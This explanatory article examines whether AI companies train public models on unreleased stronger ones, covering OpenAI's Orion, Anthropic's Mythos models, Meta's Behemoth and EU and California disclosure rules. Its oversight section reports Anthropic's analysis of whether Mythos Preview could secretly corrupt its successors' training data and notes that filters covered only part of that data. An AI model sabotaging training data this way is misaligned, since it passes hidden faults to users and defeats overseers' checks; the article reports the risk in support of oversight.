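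### Which models could Orion have taught?

The remaining possibility is that Orion taught other models before or after its release. Romero named two students, GPT-4o and o1.

The dates all but rule out the original GPT-4o, as Romero's reader had noted. On 28 May 2024, the same month it released GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", which matches the Journal's start date for the large Orion run. The Journal also described a mid-2023 run that tested a new design for Orion, with disappointing results. A model from that run could in principle have been used to train GPT-4o, but so could GPT-4.

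Orion would have had little time to help train o1. OpenAI released the first version of o1 on 12 September 2024 (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*), the same month researchers were reportedly celebrating the end of Orion's training. An unfinished Orion could have supplied some data, and a finished one could have helped with the full version of o1 in December. But according to the only reporting on the relationship, data went from o1's forerunner to Orion.

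Orion was available early enough that it could have been a teacher for o3 and GPT-4.1, both of which OpenAI released in April 2025. Outsiders disagree about how OpenAI built o3. The Decoder reports that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* argues that the o3 sold in April was probably a new model built on GPT-4.1, and that the December version had used about 100 times more computation on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The project's analysts also considered whether the December o3 was GPT-4.5 with reasoning training added, but thought this less likely, partly because it would have required so much computation in so little time. If they were wrong, Orion would have been the starting point for o3, not its teacher.

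GPT-4.1 is the most plausible student because it is a cheaper general-purpose model and came out less than two months after GPT-4.5. In the GPT-4.5 launch post, OpenAI wrote that models like GPT-4.5 would be a "foundation" for future reasoning models, but did not mention using it as a teacher. OpenAI did say it had to balance offering GPT-4.5 to developers against "building future models", but that may only mean it needed the chips. Whether OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 or any later model on GPT-4.5's output remains unsettled.

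### The AGI clause

The clause Romero quoted applied once OpenAI's board declared that the company had attained AGI. Releasing a product did not oblige the board to declare anything, so the clause does not fit his side argument that keeping GPT-5 internal spared OpenAI from declaring whether the model was AGI.

OpenAI later released both candidates for the hidden model, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and presented GPT-5 at its launch as only "a significant step along our path to AGI". OpenAI was also far from the private threshold of $100 billion in profits. In August 2025 The Algorithmic Bridge cited annualised revenue of $12 billion, before costs. Later changes to the contract can't support the argument, because a motive for hiding a model in January 2025 has to come from the terms in force at the time.

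### Romero's second version

Romero returned to the theory in August 2025, this time with an unnamed model as the teacher. He also argued that companies should keep large pretrained models such as GPT-4.5 for internal use, either to build larger models on or to turn into reasoning models. In January he had claimed that OpenAI was already doing this.

Romero's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4.5 also differs from the one in the press. He wrote that OpenAI had tried to make a large reasoning model that could also chat, and had failed because reasoning ability suffers when a model has to express itself in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's summary of the report by The Information that Romero was drawing on, the trouble was in pretraining. Changes that worked on small models stopped working on large ones, and good web data was running out. In that report, the model that lost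 ability in its chat version was o3.

Romero's claim that the original o3 was "itself distilled from a larger unnamed model" may come from the same report. The Decoder's summary mentions an o3 "teacher model", but describes it as a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained with much more computation, not as a larger model behind it. If Romero meant this model, he was right that OpenAI had a stronger internal teacher. But OpenAI had reportedly built it on GPT-4o, one of the models that the January essay had presented as a student.

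## Do AI companies hold back their strongest models to train public ones?

Every AI company has at times had a stronger model than the one it sells, because it tests a new model for weeks or months before releasing it. Romero claimed more broadly that companies choose to keep such models internal and use them to train their public ones. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged having stronger models than their products. They have disclosed much less about what they use those models to train.

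### Stronger models than the ones on sale

A week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman had an on-the-record dinner with a group of reporters in San Francisco (Platformer, *My dinner with Altman*). He told them, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," and explained that OpenAI lacked the capacity (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, and GPUs were scarce. Within days, Romero titled a section of a post in The Algorithmic Bridge "OpenAI has better models hidden in the basement".

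The remark supports the economic part of Romero's theory. But Altman did not name the models, and he did not mention training in the quoted remark. He also had a reason to bring the models up, since he was answering complaints about a launch he admitted OpenAI had botched.

One of the models he had in mind may have been a mathematics model OpenAI had announced the month before. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote on X that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Wei added that the model was not GPT-5 and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The reason given was that the model was for research and was not a finished product. Four months later, in November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model anyone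 could download, and reported that it too had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI does not appear to have named any later product as the olympiad model's direct successor.

### Claude Mythos

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first used the model internally on 24 February 2026, according to its system card (the safety and testing report that companies publish with a new model). Anthropic first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. In April it gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and published the card, the company's first system card for a model it was not putting on general sale.

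Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview for safety reasons. In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic judged that attackers would benefit if anyone could use it. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, did not require the restriction.

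On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a chart that showed it behind the company's unreleased Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use what it learned from releasing weaker models to prepare a wider release of Mythos-class ones.

That release came on 9 June, about three and a half months after staff had started using Mythos Preview. It was a newer model in two versions with identical weights (the trained parameters), Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the safeguards that separate them. When Fable 5 detects a request about a high-risk topic such as cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The public therefore got roughly Opus 4.8's ability on cybersecurity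 tasks.

Three days later Anthropic suspended access to both versions to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, after the Department of Commerce lifted the controls, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). In September Anthropic released the next model, again in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Some observers doubted that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for safety. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April, within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The comparison makes the danger look smaller, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had a different motive. The obvious alternative is that the model was too expensive to run, but Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for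 Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a third of OpenAI's price for GPT-4.5. If Mythos Preview cost about as much to run as Fable 5, Anthropic could have sold it at a price that some customers would pay.

Fear of copying affected how Anthropic released Fable 5 but did not stop the company from selling it. The model's new safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen requests) for work on competing frontier models and for attempts to distil Fable 5 (train another model on its output). At first Anthropic also limited the model's usefulness for AI research without telling users. Goldman (2026) reported that it dropped this policy within two days of the launch. Requests of this kind now also go to an Opus model.

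### A teacher that Meta announced

None of these cases shows an unreleased model training a public one. The clearest example of that comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced a much larger third, Llama 4 Behemoth, as a teacher for the smaller ones. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token, while Maverick had 400 billion and used 17 billion.

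Behemoth was still in training at the time. In its announcement, Meta described a method called codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities while the teacher is still being trained. This reduces the extra computation needed to run the teacher over the student's training text, which is one of the terms in the formula from Busbridge and colleagues. The teacher has to process most of that text for its own training anyway, so the same computation serves both models.

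Meta intended to release Behemoth. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and in July the New York Times reported that Meta's new superintelligence group had discussed abandoning it. Meta appears never to have released it. All of Meta's entries in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of models covered by the EU's disclosure rules, are for a later family called Muse.

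Romero had described something very close to this three months earlier, a giant model that was used to train smaller ones and never reached the public. But Meta had announced Behemoth by name, and according to press accounts it held the model back because its performance was disappointing. The same may be true of Claude 3.5 Opus, if the disputed report that it was used to train a later Sonnet is right.

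### What Anthropic discloses about its training data

Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 all list "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. None of these descriptions of the training data identifies the other models.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model, on an official form. The form includes a field for models "not available on the market" that generated synthetic data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its own models that were not on the market generated some of the data. It also says it may train on data from its employees' use of "internal-only model versions".

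This is the strongest evidence for the general claim, because Anthropic says that unreleased models helped to train a public one. But it does not show that those models were stronger than Opus 5. They could have been early versions of known models, small models built for one task, or versions without safeguards. Mythos Preview is a less likely candidate than it seems, because Anthropic published an EU summary for it too, which suggests that the company counts it as on the market despite the restrictions. Anthropic also considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale, so a stronger teacher for Opus 5 did not have to be secret.

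There is separate evidence that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to write data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) reports heavy internal use of the model for "coding, data generation, and other agentic use cases". It also considers whether Mythos Preview could secretly corrupt its successors' training data while writing or editing it. Anthropic would have had little reason to analyse this risk if it had ruled out using the model that way. The update does not say whether any such data went into Opus 4.7, Fable 5 or another product, and some of it may have been for tests.

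### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's EU summaries are more specific. The table compares Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 with three of OpenAI's: *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Public model | On the EU market from | Named sources of synthetic data | Sources not on the market |
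|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family | "Specialized internal" models, unnamed |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | "Specialized internal" models, unnamed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | None | Anthropic models, unnamed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | "Specialized internal" models, unnamed |

Every teacher model that OpenAI names is one it had already released, which fits the pattern of o3 and GPT-5. The "GPT-4 family" in the GPT-5.2 summary may include GPT-4.5, formerly Orion, so Orion may have helped train a later model after all, but only after its release.

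OpenAI says it uses the internal models for "targeted training objectives", such as adding examples in languages or subjects where data is scarce. That sounds more like several specialized models than one very large unreleased model. However, all three summaries use identical wording, so it is probably a standard paragraph and not a description of each training run. OpenAI also introduces its named teacher models with "including", so the list may be incomplete.

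OpenAI published no comparable list when it launched GPT-5. Its description of the training data was very brief, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The GPT-5 system card lists the public internet, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers as sources. It omits synthetic data, although at the launch event Bubeck described the curriculum written by o3. A system card that doesn't mention a teacher model is therefore poor evidence that the company didn't use one.

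Researchers at AI Accountability Lab have graded many of the EU summaries. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary about 93 percent for transparency in the part on synthetic and other data. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's Opus 5 summary 51 percent for the same part and notes that Anthropic had not listed the models that generated the data. The researchers could not find summaries for 46 other models that they think need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

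A California law known as AB 2013 also requires companies to describe their training data. In OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, the company states that it uses synthetic data to develop its systems, without linking particular teachers to particular products. Anthropic's disclosure under the same law appeared to be entirely AI-generated, according to Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

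### The Mythos 2 rumour

In August 2026, Dylan Patel proposed a theory similar to Romero's, with Mythos 2 as the hidden teacher and Mythos 3 as the student. Axios cited no document, insider or company statement to support it.

The theory is more plausible than Romero's was, because Anthropic had by then acknowledged using Mythos Preview to generate data and using unmarketed models to help train Opus 5. But neither disclosure is evidence that a Mythos 2 existed. The name is also ambiguous, as "GPT-5" was in January 2025. Anthropic's numbering went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then 5.1, so "Mythos 2" may have meant the second generation of the class, which Anthropic may since have released under another name.

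Rumours from the same circles are sometimes right. In the same week, X users speculated that Anthropic was testing a Fable 5.1, and the company released a model of that name on 1 September. A product launch could confirm that rumour, but a launch alone would not settle Patel's, which was about how Anthropic trains its models.

### Oversight of internal models

Anyone can look for dangerous abilities in a public model or check the company's test results, but outside researchers can test an internal model only if the company invites them. Anthropic itself chose to invite government bodies and other external testers to examine Mythos Preview, and to publish its risk assessment with some passages removed.

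Using an internal model as a teacher can also expose people who never use that model to its faults. In its risk update, Anthropic acknowledges that training on a model's output often passes on the model's tendencies. It considered deliberate sabotage by Mythos Preview unlikely, but the company's automatic filters covered "much, but not all" of the training data. An outsider who found a strange behaviour in a public Claude model could not trace it to an unnamed teacher.

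California has the most direct rule on internal models. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The act exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they make it available to others. AB 2013 likewise applies to systems offered to the public.

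The EU's rules also apply from release. Companies must publish a training summary for models "placed on the Union market", according to the European Commission's notice. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders find out what data companies used, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send regulators a safety report on each of their most powerful models, but the report is also due when the model goes on the market. An explanatory clause in the AI Act excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a model that writes the training data for a product.

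The EU training summary is the only one of these disclosures with a field specifically for unreleased teacher models, and Anthropic filled it in for Opus 5 with one sentence. Regulators have been able to enforce the summary requirement since 2 August 2026. According to AI Accountability Lab, the EU's AI Office is now investigating whether companies' summaries comply. The office can seek fines if they don't.
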